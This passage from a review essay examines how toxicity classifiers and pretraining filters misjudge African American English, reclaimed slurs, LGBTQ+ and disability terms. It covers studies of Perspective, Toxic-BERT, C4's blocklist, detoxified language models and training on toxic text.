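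The same team had 228 Black Americans judge passages without knowing whether a person or a model had written them. On a scale from −2 to 2, they rated AAE features as more present in GPT-4o-mini's continuations of interviews (1.18) than in transcripts of the real speakers from the same interviews (0.18). On average, the judges didn't find the models' AAE mocking or offensive, with the partial exception of Llama 3's continuations of tweets, which scored 0.14 for mockery, compared with −0.79 for the original tweets. The models had real examples of AAE in their prompts, which an ordinary chatbot wouldn't have.

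Exaggeration may also explain why the chatbots with the heaviest AAE got the worst ratings in *Finding A Voice* (2025), especially for offensiveness. They differed from the milder versions mainly in respelling more words to imitate pronunciation. A chatbot can apparently use some AAE without offending most AAE speakers, but many speakers would still rather choose when it uses AAE.

### Topics that people can't raise, or don't

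Blocked topics are central to the research on filters but come up much less in these interviews. Hobbs and colleagues found three main influences on whether people used a chatbot: the other help available to them, privacy, and what they thought the model could do. Filters may seldom have blocked these participants. The participants may also not have recognised a filter at work, since no message tells users that a page was left out of the training corpus.

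One Black participant in *Should AI Mimic People?* avoided using AI for anything to do with race. She wouldn't use ChatGPT to plan a lesson on Black history because she expected it to leave out the consequences of events, as schoolbooks had. A count of refusals would not include the questions that people like her decide not to ask.

Advocacy groups put much more weight on suppression. *Build for Everyone* (2026), a set of recommendations to AI companies from GLAAD, a leading American LGBTQ organisation, lists the removal of legitimate LGBTQ content among its main concerns. GLAAD says automated moderation often mistakes reclaimed words, humour or satire for hate speech. It asks companies to keep people involved in moderation, represent LGBTQ lives accurately in training data, stop systems from guessing users' identities, and pay outside experts for ongoing help.

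GLAAD compiled the document from published research, journalism, other organisations' reports and its own monitoring. It is advocacy, and some of its evidence is old. It cites a 2024 UNESCO study in which Llama 2 produced negative content about gay people in about 70% of instances, though GLAAD acknowledges that this finding concerns an earlier generation of models. *GLAAD Warns AI Could Amplify LGBTQ Bias* (Ellerton, 2026) describes a more recent example, in which Meta's Llama 4 reportedly recommended conversion therapy to the parent of a child who had just come out. We can't tell from one answer how often this happens, but such an answer could do serious harm, and an average bias score could easily hide it.

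GLAAD relies on LGBT Tech, another advocacy organisation, for data on public opinion. For *Bias, Privacy, and Promise*, LGBT Tech (2025) and the polling group Data for Progress surveyed 1,286 LGBTQ+ adults in the United States. Of these, 71% were concerned about AI bias in content moderation, as were 94% of the transgender respondents. LGBT Tech describes such fears as "grounded in daily realities", and they may be, but the percentages don't measure how often biased moderation happens, because people can worry about it without ever losing a post and may not know why a post was removed.

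The next edition, LGBT Tech's *ctrl+alt+lgbt* (2026), comes closer to counting incidents. 72% of its respondents had experienced anti-LGBTQ+ harassment online, and "meaningful shares" reported takedowns, reduced visibility or account penalties. These experiences come from online platforms, so they don't show how often chatbot answers are blocked.

### People who want more filtering

In LGBT Tech's 2025 survey, 65% of respondents thought AI could help combat harassment and hate speech, and 71% worried about bias in moderation. If everyone answered both questions, at least 36% held both views (71 + 65 − 100).

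In *Cold, Calculated, and Condescending*, disabled participants rated ableist comments as more toxic than AI systems did. This gave them a reason to want stricter filters, because a filter that relied on those systems' scores would let through some of the abuse they most wanted caught.

Much less is known about what people outside Western countries want. Phutane and Vashistha point out in *Disability Across Cultures* that most research on online ableism concerns Western audiences and models, although disabled people in India face especially high levels of hate online.

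One exception comes from Taiwan, where LGBTQ+ participants in *Surfacing and Applying Meaning* (2026) tried Queerbot, a chatbot that draws on community members' experiences. Several used it to find weak points in their arguments before answering hostile posts. One trans participant said she replied to transphobic posts hoping to reach a teenager who might otherwise believe them. Some participants also wanted control over who could enter the space, to keep hostile people out. But participants preparing replies needed the chatbot to work with abusive text, which a filter that blocked every transphobic post at the input would have prevented.

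## How toxicity classifiers come to mistake identity and dialect for abuse

An early version of Jigsaw's toxicity classifier gave a high score to the sentence "I am a gay man". It had learned from its training comments to treat the word "gay" as a sign of toxicity. The way people collect such comments and the way they label them can both teach a classifier to treat a group's name or dialect as a sign of abuse.

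### Collecting the comments

In *Measuring and Mitigating Unintended Bias in Text Classification* (2017), Dixon, Li and colleagues at Jigsaw looked for the cause in the data they had used to train the classifier, 127,820 comments from the pages where Wikipedia's editors discuss articles. The word "gay" appeared in 3% of the toxic comments but in only 0.5% of comments overall. About 9.6% of the comments in their test sample were toxic, which implies that roughly 58% of the comments containing "gay" were toxic (3% × 9.6% ÷ 0.5%). *Demographics Should Not Be the Reason of Toxicity* (2020) puts the figure at 57.4% of 868 comments.

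Other identity terms were less skewed. "Queer" was five times as common in toxic comments as overall and "Muslim" twice as common, while "black" was only slightly more common and "heterosexual" slightly less.

Researchers can make the skew worse by searching for offensive words, which they often do because a random sample contains little abuse. *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection* (Sap, Card and colleagues, 2019) describes a widely used set of 24,783 tweets that began with a search for 1,000 terms from an online list of hate speech. Raters labelled 77% of the tweets offensive, so a classifier trained on them gets few examples of ordinary talk. In another popular dataset, a single user wrote 99% of the racist tweets, so a classifier could do well on that data by learning one person's habits.

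Recent datasets have the same problem. In *Something Just Like TRuST* (2025), 74.9% of the texts about Black people are toxic, compared with 38.3% of those that target no group. *KIT-TIP-NLP at MultiPride* (2026) describes a set of English, Spanish and Italian tweets collected to study reclaimed slurs, and even there reclaimed uses are far rarer than other uses.

Part of the imbalance is real, since people aim more abuse at some groups than at others. The imbalance becomes misleading when a developer applies the classifier to text where abuse is rarer, such as a chatbot's answers to questions about history or health.

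### Labelling them

Raters usually judge a comment without knowing its context or its writer, so they can easily misjudge dialect. In an example from Sap and colleagues, Perspective scored "I saw him yesterday" at 6% and "I saw his ass yesterday" at 95%. In AAE, "his ass" can mean "him", and speakers don't take the sentence as rude. Raters who don't know this may well mark it as toxic. *An Information Retrieval Approach to Building Datasets for Hate Speech Detection* (2021) notes that people who don't speak AAE are over-represented on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where researchers hire many of their raters.

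The instructions given to raters matter too. Jigsaw publicly defines a toxic comment as one that is rude or unreasonable and also likely to drive people away. *Bye Bye Perspective API* (Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026) reports that Jigsaw's labelling scheme let raters call a comment toxic if it met either of these two conditions. A rater could therefore mark a mock insult between friends as toxic just for being rude, even if it would drive nobody away.

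Sap and colleagues tested how much the missing information about the writer matters. They gave 1,351 tweets to Mechanical Turk workers, about three quarters of them white, and collected five ratings per tweet in each of three conditions. Some workers saw only the tweet, some also saw its likely dialect, and others also saw the writer's likely race. When workers saw only the tweet, 42.5% of the ratings of AAE tweets said that the tweet could offend someone. This fell to 33.1% when workers were shown the likely dialect and 30.1% when they were shown the likely race. The share of ratings in which workers were offended themselves fell less, from 26.9% to 23.2% with dialect and 18.0% with race, and only the drop for race was statistically significant.

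These drops may partly reflect informed workers following a hint in their instructions, which also said that certain words are usually less toxic when members of a minority use them. *Handling Bias in Toxic Speech Detection* (2022) warns that telling raters about a writer's dialect or race can also bring out the raters' prejudices.

Raters' beliefs also affect the labels. *Annotators with Attitudes* (2021) found that raters who scored higher on a scale of racist beliefs were more likely to call AAE toxic and less likely to call anti-Black language toxic, as Sabadin, Harding and Kingston (2026) recount in *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical*. The 2021 study also found that Perspective's scores for anti-Black language matched these raters' judgements better than those of other raters.

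Hiring raters from the affected group helps, but they may not agree with one another. Chance, Pattichis and colleagues (2026), in *IYKYK (But AI Doesn't)*, asked 21 people to judge posts containing a slur their own community had reclaimed. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce, agreement averaged 0.15 for the anti-gay f-word, 0.06 for the n-word and 0.21 for the b-word. One rater read a post containing the b-word as a reference to Beyoncé, and another thought it was nonsense. Averaging the raters' votes would hide this disagreement.

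Better labels would not correct the skew in the sample. *Demoting Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection* (2020) points out that a classifier can learn a false link between AAE and abuse even when every label is correct, and can then amplify it.

### From a word to a blocked sentence

A calculation with invented numbers shows how the skew can get a harmless sentence blocked. Suppose a classifier has to score "My brother is gay and teaches chemistry", and half of the training comments containing "gay" were toxic. Based on that word alone, the odds that the sentence is toxic are 1 to 1. Suppose also that neutral wording like the rest of the sentence is four times as likely to appear in harmless text as in toxic text. The odds then fall to 1 to 4, so the sentence gets a toxicity score of 0.20.

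Now suppose that where the filter will run, only one in ten texts containing "gay" is toxic. The odds start at 1 to 9, and the neutral wording lowers them to 1 to 36. The probability is 1/37, so the sentence should score about 0.03. If the developer sets the threshold at 0.1, the filter blocks the sentence even though its correct score is well below the threshold. If we replace the invented half with the real 57.4% from the Wikipedia comments, the filter's score rises to about 0.25.

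A threshold of 0.5 would let the sentence through in every case, so for mild sentences like this one, the skew matters most when the filter is strict. Real classifiers don't do this calculation explicitly, and their scores can be harder to interpret. According to *Bye Bye Perspective API*, Jigsaw normalised Perspective's scores against a set of texts that was half toxic and half harmless, a mix unlike most real text. A score of 0.5 therefore doesn't necessarily mean that half of all readers would object.

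A neural network can in principle learn that "gay" means something different in an insult and in a biography. Dixon and colleagues explain that their classifier was trained on so few harmless uses of such words that it made few errors by relying on the word alone. Toxic comments also tended to be short, which may have made the classifier more likely to flag a brief sentence like "I am a gay man". When the team added harmless text containing the affected words, error rates became more even across identity terms, whereas adding the same amount of random text didn't help. This is good evidence that the imbalance in the training data helped cause the problem.

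### Swapping one word at a time

To measure the bias, Dixon and colleagues wrote template sentences and filled the gap in each with different identity terms. "I am a [term] person, ask me anything" is harmless whichever term goes in, and "I hate all [term]" is always toxic. The templates produced 77,000 examples, half of them toxic.

The original classifier's false-positive rate varied widely between terms, but its overall results gave little sign of this. Its AUC, the chance that it scores a randomly chosen toxic comment above a randomly chosen harmless one, was 96% on ordinary Wikipedia comments and 95% on the templates.

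Garg, Limtiaco and colleagues (2019) used the same kind of swap in *Counterfactual Fairness in Text Classification through Robustness*. They report that toxicity classifiers labelled "Some people are gay" toxic and "Some people are straight" harmless.

Narayanan Venkit, Srinath and Wilson of Pennsylvania State University applied the technique to disability in *Automated Ableism* (2023). They took sentences from Reddit and Twitter that contained "disability" or "disabled" and swapped in other terms, producing 4,201 sentences. They scored these with two versions of Toxic-BERT, a free classifier trained on comments that Jigsaw released. The second version was trained on a dataset that Jigsaw published for a competition on unintended bias.

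| Terms in the sentence | Original Toxic-BERT | Later version |
|---|---|---|
| Everyday disability terms ("deaf", "blind", "autistic") | 0.48 | 0.25 |
| Clinical terms ("hearing loss", "visual impairment") | 0.10 | 0.07 |
| Terms for non-disabled people ("neurotypical", "non-disabled") | 0.08 | 0.06 |

Clinical terms scored almost as low as terms for non-disabled people, so the classifiers were apparently not reacting to disability as a topic. More likely, everyday terms scored higher because words such as "blind" and "autistic" also appear in insults, while "visual impairment" rarely does. The everyday group also included "mentally handicapped", a dated phrase that many people find offensive, which may have raised the group's average.

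The effect was much smaller in simple sentences the researchers wrote themselves, such as "My deaf neighbour has a butterfly garden". In these sentences, an everyday disability term raised the average score by 0.06 in the original version and by 0.10 in the later one. The later version did better on the social media sentences but worse on these, so developers using different tests could disagree about which version is less biased.

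### One threshold, unequal errors

A single threshold affects groups differently when the classifier gives one group's harmless texts higher scores. Dixon and colleagues illustrate this with an imaginary classifier that scores comments about tall, average-height and short people. Within each group, it scores toxic comments above harmless ones 93% of the time. But it gives every comment about short people extra points, so many harmless comments about them score higher than toxic comments about tall people. When the researchers mix the groups, the figure falls to 79%. A developer who tested each group separately would see three equally good results and miss the bias.

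Sap and colleagues found a real case in which accuracy was misleading. They trained a classifier on the 24,783 tweets and used a separate program to sort the test tweets by dialect, based on their vocabulary. The classifier was more accurate on AAE tweets (94.3%) than on tweets in English associated with white users (87.5%), but it wrongly labelled 46.3% of the harmless AAE tweets offensive, compared with 9.0% of the harmless tweets in the other group.

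Both results are possible because raters labelled so few of the AAE tweets in this dataset harmless. As an invented example, suppose they labelled 900 of 1,000 AAE tweets offensive and 100 harmless. If the classifier misses 18 of the offensive tweets and wrongly flags 46 of the harmless ones, it makes only 64 errors. Its accuracy is 93.6%, even though it flags almost half of the harmless tweets.

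The true rate may be even worse. If raters wrongly marked a friendly AAE tweet as offensive and the classifier agreed, the test counts the classifier's label as correct.

The classifier was also biased on tweets outside the dataset. It was about twice as likely to label tweets offensive if they were in AAE, and about 1.5 times as likely if they were by self-identified African American users rather than white users. Sap and colleagues had no toxicity labels for these tweets, so they assumed that tweets in each dialect are equally toxic on average. Davidson, Bhattacharya and Weber (2019), in *Racial Bias in Hate Speech and Abusive Language Detection Datasets*, trained classifiers on five Twitter datasets and found bias in the same direction in all five, so a quirk of one dataset is unlikely to explain it.

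Measuring bias at a single threshold can also mislead. Borkan, Dixon and colleagues (2019) warn in *Nuanced Metrics for Measuring Unintended Bias with Real Data for Text Classification* that the choice of threshold can drastically change how biased a classifier looks. In the chemistry teacher example, a test at a threshold of 0.5 would find no problem.

The harm also depends on what happens to a flagged text. Dixon and colleagues point out that if a website's moderators review the highest-scoring comments first, harmless comments containing "gay" might appear sooner than others. An automatic filter on a chatbot, by contrast, blocks the answer.

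### When the right label depends on the speaker

Reclaimed slurs are harder still to classify, because whether they are harmful depends on who wrote them, which the text doesn't always show. Dorn, Morstatter and colleagues (2024), in *Harmful Speech Detection by Language Models Exhibits Gender-Queer Dialect Bias*, built 109 templates from tweets by people with non-binary pronouns in their profiles, and filled each with different LGBTQ+ slurs. Six gender-queer raters (transgender or non-binary people, in the paper's usage) shared the work of judging each text twice, once as though a member of the group named by the slur had written it and once as though an outsider had. They called 15.5% of the texts harmful in the first case and 82.4% in the second. A classifier given only the words scores both versions the same, so it is bound to misjudge many of them.

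Sometimes the text shows that the writer belongs to the group, for instance when someone uses a slur for a group and then writes "some of us". Dorn and colleagues tested classifiers on 464 texts that both raters thought clearly came from a member of the group. Of the texts that Perspective flagged, the raters considered only 8% harmful. For Detoxify, the free software package that includes Toxic-BERT, the figure was 4%.

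These percentages look worse than they would in a more balanced test, because harmful texts were rare and even a fairly accurate classifier would have raised many false alarms. The team also built the templates from tweets that Detoxify had scored as highly toxic, so the test doesn't measure how often Detoxify misjudges reclaimed slurs in general. But Perspective wasn't used to select the tweets, and it also did badly.

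Dorn and colleagues also asked three language models, including GPT-3.5, to score the texts for harm. The models' scores depended much more on which slur was used than the raters' judgements did. The choice of slur explained no more than 5% of the variation in the raters' judgements, but at least 19% in the models' scores when the prompt gave no information about the writer.

Sabadin and colleagues describe a 2021 test of four systems, two of them commercial, on HateCheck, a set of short test sentences. The systems handled harmless swearing almost perfectly but got only about 18% to 40% of harmless reclaimed slurs right. These results fit the idea that classifiers learn from whatever harmless examples they get. Training data contains plenty of sentences like "That's a great fucking idea" but far fewer friendly uses of slurs, so the systems had much less chance to learn that a reclaimed slur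 is often harmless.

### Newer tests

Developers have since replaced or retrained most of the classifiers in these studies, so the old error rates no longer describe current products, but the bias has lasted. The commercial services that Hartmann and colleagues audited in 2025 still relied on group names, and *How AI Fails* (2025) found that Toxic-BERT wrongly flagged harmless AAE posts more often than standard English ones at every threshold except the extremes. The median AAE post scored only about 0.05, however, and would pass most filters. The extra false positives came from a minority of posts with much higher scores.

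Chance and colleagues tested Perspective on 300 posts, 100 for each of their three slurs. For each post, raters said whether they would want a moderation system to report it as hate speech if the writer belonged to the group the slur targets, and if the writer did not. The researchers compared the share who said yes in each case with Perspective's score for identity attacks. For posts with the n-word, Perspective's scores were much closer to Black raters' judgments of outsiders using the word (an average gap of 0.14) than to their judgments of Black writers using it (0.42). Perspective scored none of these posts below 0.40.

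The other slurs didn't follow this pattern. For the f-word the two gaps were almost equal (0.31 and 0.30), and for the b-word Perspective was slightly closer to the raters' views of in-group writers (0.18, compared with 0.22). The b-word is now common in advertising and brand names, so the classifier's training data probably contains many more harmless uses of it. The team recruited only a few raters, through professional networks for AI researchers, and doesn't claim that they represent any community as a whole.

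Later in 2026, Chance and Chang (*Policy Over Purpose*) reused the 300 posts to test eight newer systems based on language models, including four built for moderation. Agreement with the raters' majority view ranged from slightly worse than chance to modest (−0.10 to 0.30, where 0 is chance), and for the n-word it was below zero for nearly every system. The accuracy figures made this hard to see because about 59% of the posts were reclaimed uses, so a program that called every post reclaimed would have been right that often. Only two systems ever beat that rate, and only after the researchers added definitions of reclaimed and derogatory use to the prompt.

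## Removing toxic text from the training data

Developers also use toxicity classifiers, along with cruder word lists, to filter training data, so the classifiers' mistakes can affect what a language model learns.

### Words, web addresses and scores

A blocklist, the simplest pretraining filter, removes any page that contains a listed word, whatever the page is about. In *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora*, Dodge, Sap and colleagues (2021) examined the best-known corpus filtered this way, the Colossal Clean Crawled Corpus (C4), which many language models have been trained on. Its makers started with a snapshot of the web from April 2019 and kept only pages that a language detector classified as English with at least 99% probability. They dropped lines without closing punctuation and pages with fewer than five sentences. They also dropped every page with a word from the "List of Dirty, Naughty,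 Obscene, or Otherwise Bad Words", which includes "sex" and "porn" as well as slurs.

The list was originally meant to keep such words out of a search engine's autocomplete suggestions. A needless match there removes one suggestion, but in a corpus it removes an entire page, and long pages are the most likely to match. If one word in 10,000 were on the list and such words turned up at random, a 400-word page would have about a 4% chance of containing one, and a 4,000-word page about a 33% chance. Consistent with this, the blocklist removed about 8% of C4's pages but 21% of its text, so the removed pages were on average more than three times as long as those it kept.

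Some developers reject whole websites before they process any text. *The RefinedWeb Dataset for Falcon LLM* (2023) describes a filter that combines a blocklist of 4.6 million domains with a score for suspicious words in the web address. For the multilingual OSCAR corpus, *Towards a Cleaner Document-Oriented Multilingual Crawled Corpus* (2022) adopts a list that schools normally use to control internet access. The list covers pornography sites, social networks and other places where users can post adult material, so a developer who dropped every listed site could lose ordinary posts as well. *Building a Large Japanese Web Corpus for Large Language Models* (2024) reports setting thresholds to catch as much harmful material as possible, and acknowledges that its blocklist therefore includes many harmless sites.

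A classifier filter can keep a medical article that contains the word "sex", which a blocklist can't, but it brings in the classifier's biases.

### What the blocklist removed from C4

Dodge and colleagues identified the pages the blocklist removed by comparing C4 with a version that had gone through every other step. They sampled 100,000 of these pages at random and used software to sort them into 50 groups by vocabulary. Only 16 groups, containing 31% of the pages, were largely sexual. Others dealt with science, medicine, law or politics. Most of what the blocklist removed was evidently not pornography, though some of the non-sexual pages may still have been hateful, since the software sorted by topic.

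The team then looked at words for gender, sexual orientation, race and religion, and compared how often documents containing each word were removed with how often this would happen by chance. Words for sexual orientation, including "lesbian", "gay", "bisexual" and "heterosexual", had the strongest link with removal. In a hand-checked sample of 50 removed documents, 22% of those mentioning "lesbian" and 36% of those mentioning "gay" were neither offensive nor sexual. Several were about same-sex marriage or relationships. Most of this small sample was therefore material the filter was meant to remove, but the filter also removed a good deal of ordinary writing about gay life from the C4 training data.

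Dodge and colleagues estimated dialect with software trained on 60 million tweets and US census data, which assigned each page to the most likely of four categories. The blocklist removed 42% of pages in African American English (AAE) and 32% in Hispanic-aligned English, compared with 6.2% in white-aligned English. The 42% may be too high, because a reclaimed slur could both trigger the blocklist and lead the software to label the page AAE. The figure also doesn't measure how many of the removed pages were abusive.

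After all the filtering, AAE made up only 0.07% of C4's pages. The removal rates imply that its share before the blocklist was about 0.11%, so it was already very scarce. The web pages in the snapshot may have contained little AAE, or the earlier filtering steps may have removed it. Those steps cut the corpus from 1.1 billion pages to 395 million, far more than the blocklist did, and their rules about punctuation and sentence counts could easily discard informal writing.

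This helps answer whether filtering explains why base models predict AAE so badly, which Yang's experiments left open. In a corpus like C4, a blocklist alone probably isn't the main reason, because more than 99.8% of the pages would have been in other varieties even without it.

### Whose pages other filters remove

In *What Are They Filtering Out?*, Stranisci and Hardmeier (2026) compared seven of the many filters available to developers on the same text. They took five samples of about 100,000 English pages each from an August 2024 web crawl, identified the people named in them, and looked up their gender and origin in a database built mainly from Wikidata. They divided the people into Western and "post-colonial", a category that also includes minorities in Western countries, such as African Americans. They measured the share of each group's mentions that each filter removed.

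| Filter | Western men | Western women | Post-colonial men | Post-colonial women |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C4's blocklist | 2.3% | 4.2% | 1.6% | 3.0% |
| HateBase word list | 0.4% | 0.5% | 0.6% | 0.9% |
| Perspective (threshold 0.8) | 0.11% | 0.13% | 0.11% | 0.11% |
| FastText toxicity classifier | 0.3% | 0.9% | 0.3% | 0.7% |
| profanity-check classifier | 0.21% | 0.89% | 0.22% | 0.52% |
| Similarity to Wikipedia | 15.1% | 12.7% | 17.2% | 11.2% |
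| Similarity to OpenWebText | 44.6% | 33.1% | 42.6% | 33.4% |

Stranisci and Hardmeier conclude that word lists and toxicity classifiers systematically remove mentions of women more often than mentions of men. The evidence is strong for C4's blocklist and for the FastText and profanity-check classifiers. It is weak for Perspective, which removed almost nothing at this threshold and treated post-colonial women the same as men. Pornography also explains part of the gap. Among the Western women whose mentions were removed, the most common occupation was pornographic actor, which wasn't in the top five before filtering. The men's occupations barely changed. Stranisci and Hardmeier acknowledge that removing such material isn't necessarily bad, but it changes which women appear in the training data.

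Some matches had little to do with abuse. "Married to" was among the five most frequent matches with the HateBase list. The most frequent match with C4's blocklist was "dick", which must often have been a name, since the sentences name people. The classifiers also disagreed. Profanity-check flagged only 35.8% of the sentences that FastText flagged, so whether a text is removed can depend on which classifier the developer uses.

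The last two rows of the table show "quality" filters, which keep pages that resemble an approved source. They removed far more text than the toxicity filters and affected men more, but they didn't remove much abuse. The filter based on OpenWebText, a collection of pages that Reddit users had linked to, kept 69.3% of the sentences that the other filters considered harmful, but only 55% of all sentences.

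Stranisci and Hardmeier studied people mentioned on web pages, most of them well known enough to have a Wikipedia article. In *AboutMe*, Lucy, Gururangan and colleagues (2024) instead studied the people who create websites. They collected 10.3 million websites with an "about" page, extracted the creators' occupations, interests and locations, and applied ten quality and language filters. None was a toxicity filter, but developers usually filter the same corpus for toxicity too, so the losses can add up.

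Lucy and colleagues scored web pages with a quality filter modelled on GPT-3's. Dropping the lowest-scoring 10% of pages removed 33% of those from home inspectors' websites. Pages by people in less prestigious occupations scored slightly lower overall. One language detector was 2.4 times as likely to remove a page linked to East Asia as one linked to Northern Europe, although an earlier step had already limited the dataset to pages probably in English. Some low-scoring pages mixed English with another language, and others contained names the detector didn't recognise as English.

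The filters didn't always favour the powerful. Individuals' pages survived more often than organisations', which the researchers hadn't expected, and a country's wealth wasn't significantly related to its scores. Lucy and colleagues chose not to examine race or gender because few people state them on such pages, so their results can't show how these filters affect Black or queer writers. They also point out that some writers would rather not have their pages in a training corpus.

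### Training models on what is left

The studies of C4 and other corpora show which text is missing, but not how its absence affects a model. Welbl, Glaese and colleagues at DeepMind tested this in *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models* (2021). They trained a model with 1.4 billion parameters (another name for weights) on C4, and trained the same design on three filtered versions of C4, which excluded every page that Perspective scored above 0.2, 0.1 and 0.05 respectively.

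These thresholds are very strict, and 78% of C4's pages scored above the lowest. The harmless sentence about a gay chemistry teacher in the earlier example scored about 0.25, so it would have exceeded all three.

The team tested each model on RealToxicityPrompts and counted how often at least one of the 25 continuations of a prompt scored above 0.5 for toxicity. They also measured each model's loss on text it hadn't trained on.

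| Pages removed | Pages kept | Chance of toxic output, toxic openings | Chance of toxic output, other openings | Loss on low-scoring text | Loss on high-scoring text |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 0.87 | 0.44 | 2.30 | 2.62 |
| Above 0.2 | 85% | 0.63 | 0.28 | 2.33 | 3.16 |
| Above 0.1 | 57% | 0.56 | 0.20 | 2.32 | 3.28 |
| Above 0.05 | 22% | 0.41 | 0.17 | 2.47 | 3.52 |

Here "low-scoring" means below 0.1 and "high-scoring" means 0.5 or above. Filtering worked as intended, and human raters also judged the filtered models' output less toxic. But even with the strictest filter, there was a 41% chance of at least one toxic continuation after a toxic opening. A model can apparently pick up a hostile tone from its prompt even when its training text contained very little hostility.

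Filtering mostly worsened the model's performance on the kind of text that the filter had removed. With the strictest filter, loss rose by 0.17 on low-scoring text and by 0.90 on high-scoring text, which correspond to perplexity increases of about 19% and 146%. Even the mildest filter raised loss on high-scoring text by 0.54, while loss on low-scoring text barely moved. A developer who tested only ordinary, polite text would have concluded that the mildest filter did almost no harm.

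Strict filtering also weakened the model more generally. Its average loss rose to about that of an unfiltered model less than a third of its size, and its accuracy at guessing the last word of a passage fell from 50.1% to 34.9%. Part of this decline may come from training on fewer pages, but a smaller corpus alone wouldn't explain why loss rose five times as much on high-scoring text as on low-scoring text.

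### Which groups bear the cost

Welbl and colleagues next compared loss on text about different groups. Because some kinds of text are inherently harder to predict, they measured how much each filtered model's loss exceeded the unfiltered model's on the same text.

The unfiltered model predicted Wikipedia sentences about female and male actors about equally well (losses of 3.414 and 3.412). After filtering, loss rose more for the sentences about women. It also rose more for sentences about minority ethnic groups than for those about European Americans. The rise was largest for text about Hispanic Americans, which the unfiltered model had predicted better than text about European Americans (3.46, compared with 3.68). The filter therefore introduced some new disparities and widened old ones.

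The unfiltered model's loss was 5.53 on tweets in African American English (AAE) and 4.77 on white-aligned tweets, so its perplexity was more than twice as high on the AAE tweets. Filtering widened this gap by raising loss more on the AAE tweets. The unfiltered model was trained on C4, from which a blocklist had already removed some pages in AAE. Together with the corpus figures, these results suggest that AAE is also scarce in training data for other reasons, and that filtering worsens the shortage.

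The automatic scores also became less reliable as the filter grew stricter. Among the strictest model's outputs that Perspective scored above 0.5, 30.2% contained the word "gay". Human raters found that, after strong detoxification, most of the outputs with very high scores weren't toxic. To take an invented example, suppose a classifier flags 100 outputs, 80 abusive and 20 harmless mentions of gay people. If filtering then removes 72 of the abusive outputs but only eight of the harmless ones, 12 of the 20 that remain are harmless. Most of the classifier's flags are now errors, even though the classifier hasn't changed. Filtering further to lower the score would mainly remove mentions of gay people.

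When the researchers used tweets as prompts, human raters saw little difference in toxicity between the models' continuations of AAE tweets and those of white-aligned tweets, which goes against the idea that AAE speakers get more abuse in return. On a scale from 0 to 1, the unfiltered model's continuations averaged 0.11 after AAE tweets and 0.10 after white-aligned ones. For the most strictly filtered model, the averages were 0.02 and 0.04. Perspective, however, rated the continuations of AAE tweets as more toxic for both models. With the unfiltered model, the chance of at least one toxic continuation was 0.72 for AAE tweets and 0.59 for white-aligned ones. With the filtered model, it was 0.22 and 0.14.

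Perspective may have been reacting partly to dialect in the continuations. But with only 100 continuations in each condition, the human ratings could have missed a modest difference. They also measured only the toxicity of the output, so they don't contradict the finding that the filtered model became worse at predicting AAE.

The raters got no information about dialect or race. Welbl and colleagues defend this choice by arguing that a language model has no identity, so it isn't safe for one to use reclaimed slurs even if members of the group can. They accept that this would be wrong for some applications. The argument is reasonable for what a model writes, but a pretraining filter also affects what it can understand, and a chatbot may need to understand users who use reclaimed slurs even if it never uses them itself.

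### Recognising abuse

A model that has seen little abuse may also be worse at identifying it. Welbl and colleagues found a modest effect when they trained a small toxicity classifier on each model's internal representations. The classifier's F1 score, which combines missed abuse and false alarms, fell from 0.78 with the unfiltered model to 0.73 with the most strictly filtered one.

Longpre, Yauney and colleagues (2023), in *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data*, tested more thoroughly how well models recognise toxic text. They filtered C4 with Perspective at five thresholds from 0.95 down to 0.3, trained a model with 1.5 billion parameters on each version, and then trained each model further on the same labelled examples of offensive and harmless text. The most heavily filtered models wrote the least toxic text but were the worst at recognising it, so the later training didn't make up for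 what the filter had removed.

The team also tried an "inverse" filter that removed only the pages with the lowest toxicity scores. It produced the best recognition on every test. It also raised average performance in answering questions by 1.7%, while the strictest toxicity filter lowered it by 2.7%. Longpre and colleagues suggest that the strictest filter may have done worse simply because it left only 61% of the pages. But what a filter removes seems to matter as well as how much, because one of their quality filters left only 46% of the pages and still raised performance by 0.7%.

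Quality filtering made the models more likely to write toxic text, which fits Stranisci and Hardmeier's finding that harmful sentences tend to survive it. Books help show why, since Perspective scored them high for toxicity and the quality classifier scored them high for quality. They contain swearing and sex along with well-edited prose.

A model's reduced ability to recognise toxic text matters most to people who want help against abuse, including the many LGBTQ+ respondents in LGBT Tech's survey who thought AI could combat harassment. A moderation system built on a heavily filtered model could miss more of the abuse aimed at them. The effect may be smaller in today's much larger models, which are trained on so much text that even a filtered corpus could contain enough abuse for them to learn to recognise it.

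### Keeping toxic text on purpose

In *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) argue that toxic training text can make a finished model less toxic. Their reasoning depends on how models represent concepts, which is roughly as directions in the space of a model's internal numbers. A model has more concepts than this space has dimensions, so the directions overlap. Li and colleagues define a concept's entanglement as the largest absolute cosine similarity between its direction and that of any other concept. A value of 0 means the direction is at right angles to all the others, and 1 means it lies along the same line as another.

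Li and colleagues first trained tiny models to represent 12 patterns in four dimensions, where some overlap is unavoidable. When a rare pattern became more common in the training data, its overlap with the other patterns fell towards their level. If toxicity works the same way, a model trained on very little abuse will represent toxicity in a way that overlaps with unrelated concepts, and pushing the model away from toxicity will also push it away from those concepts. They didn't test whether these include gay identity or AAE, but the biases of toxicity classifiers give reason to worry that they do.

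They then trained language models with about one billion parameters on C4 plus varying amounts of text from 4chan, an anonymous forum known for extreme content. The amount of C4 text stayed the same, so a lack of it couldn't explain any harm. Without further treatment, the models wrote more toxic text as the share of 4chan rose to 20%. When given openings from ToxiGen, a dataset of statements about 13 demographic groups, the model trained only on C4 wrote text with an average toxicity score of 41 out of 100, compared with 50 for the model trained with 10% 4chan text.

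When the researchers steered the models away from toxicity by adjusting their internal activations as they generated text, the 4chan model went from being the more toxic of the two to the less toxic. With weak steering, the toxicity scores were 36 for the C4 model and 16 for the 4chan model. Strong steering lowered them to 20 and 3, but it did more harm to the 4chan model's ability to predict ordinary text, raising its loss to 3.23, compared with 2.88 for the C4 model. The fairest comparison is therefore between the weakly steered 4chan model and the strongly steered C4 model. The 4chan model was both less toxic (16 compared with 20) and better at predicting ordinary text (a loss of 2.65 compared with 2.88).

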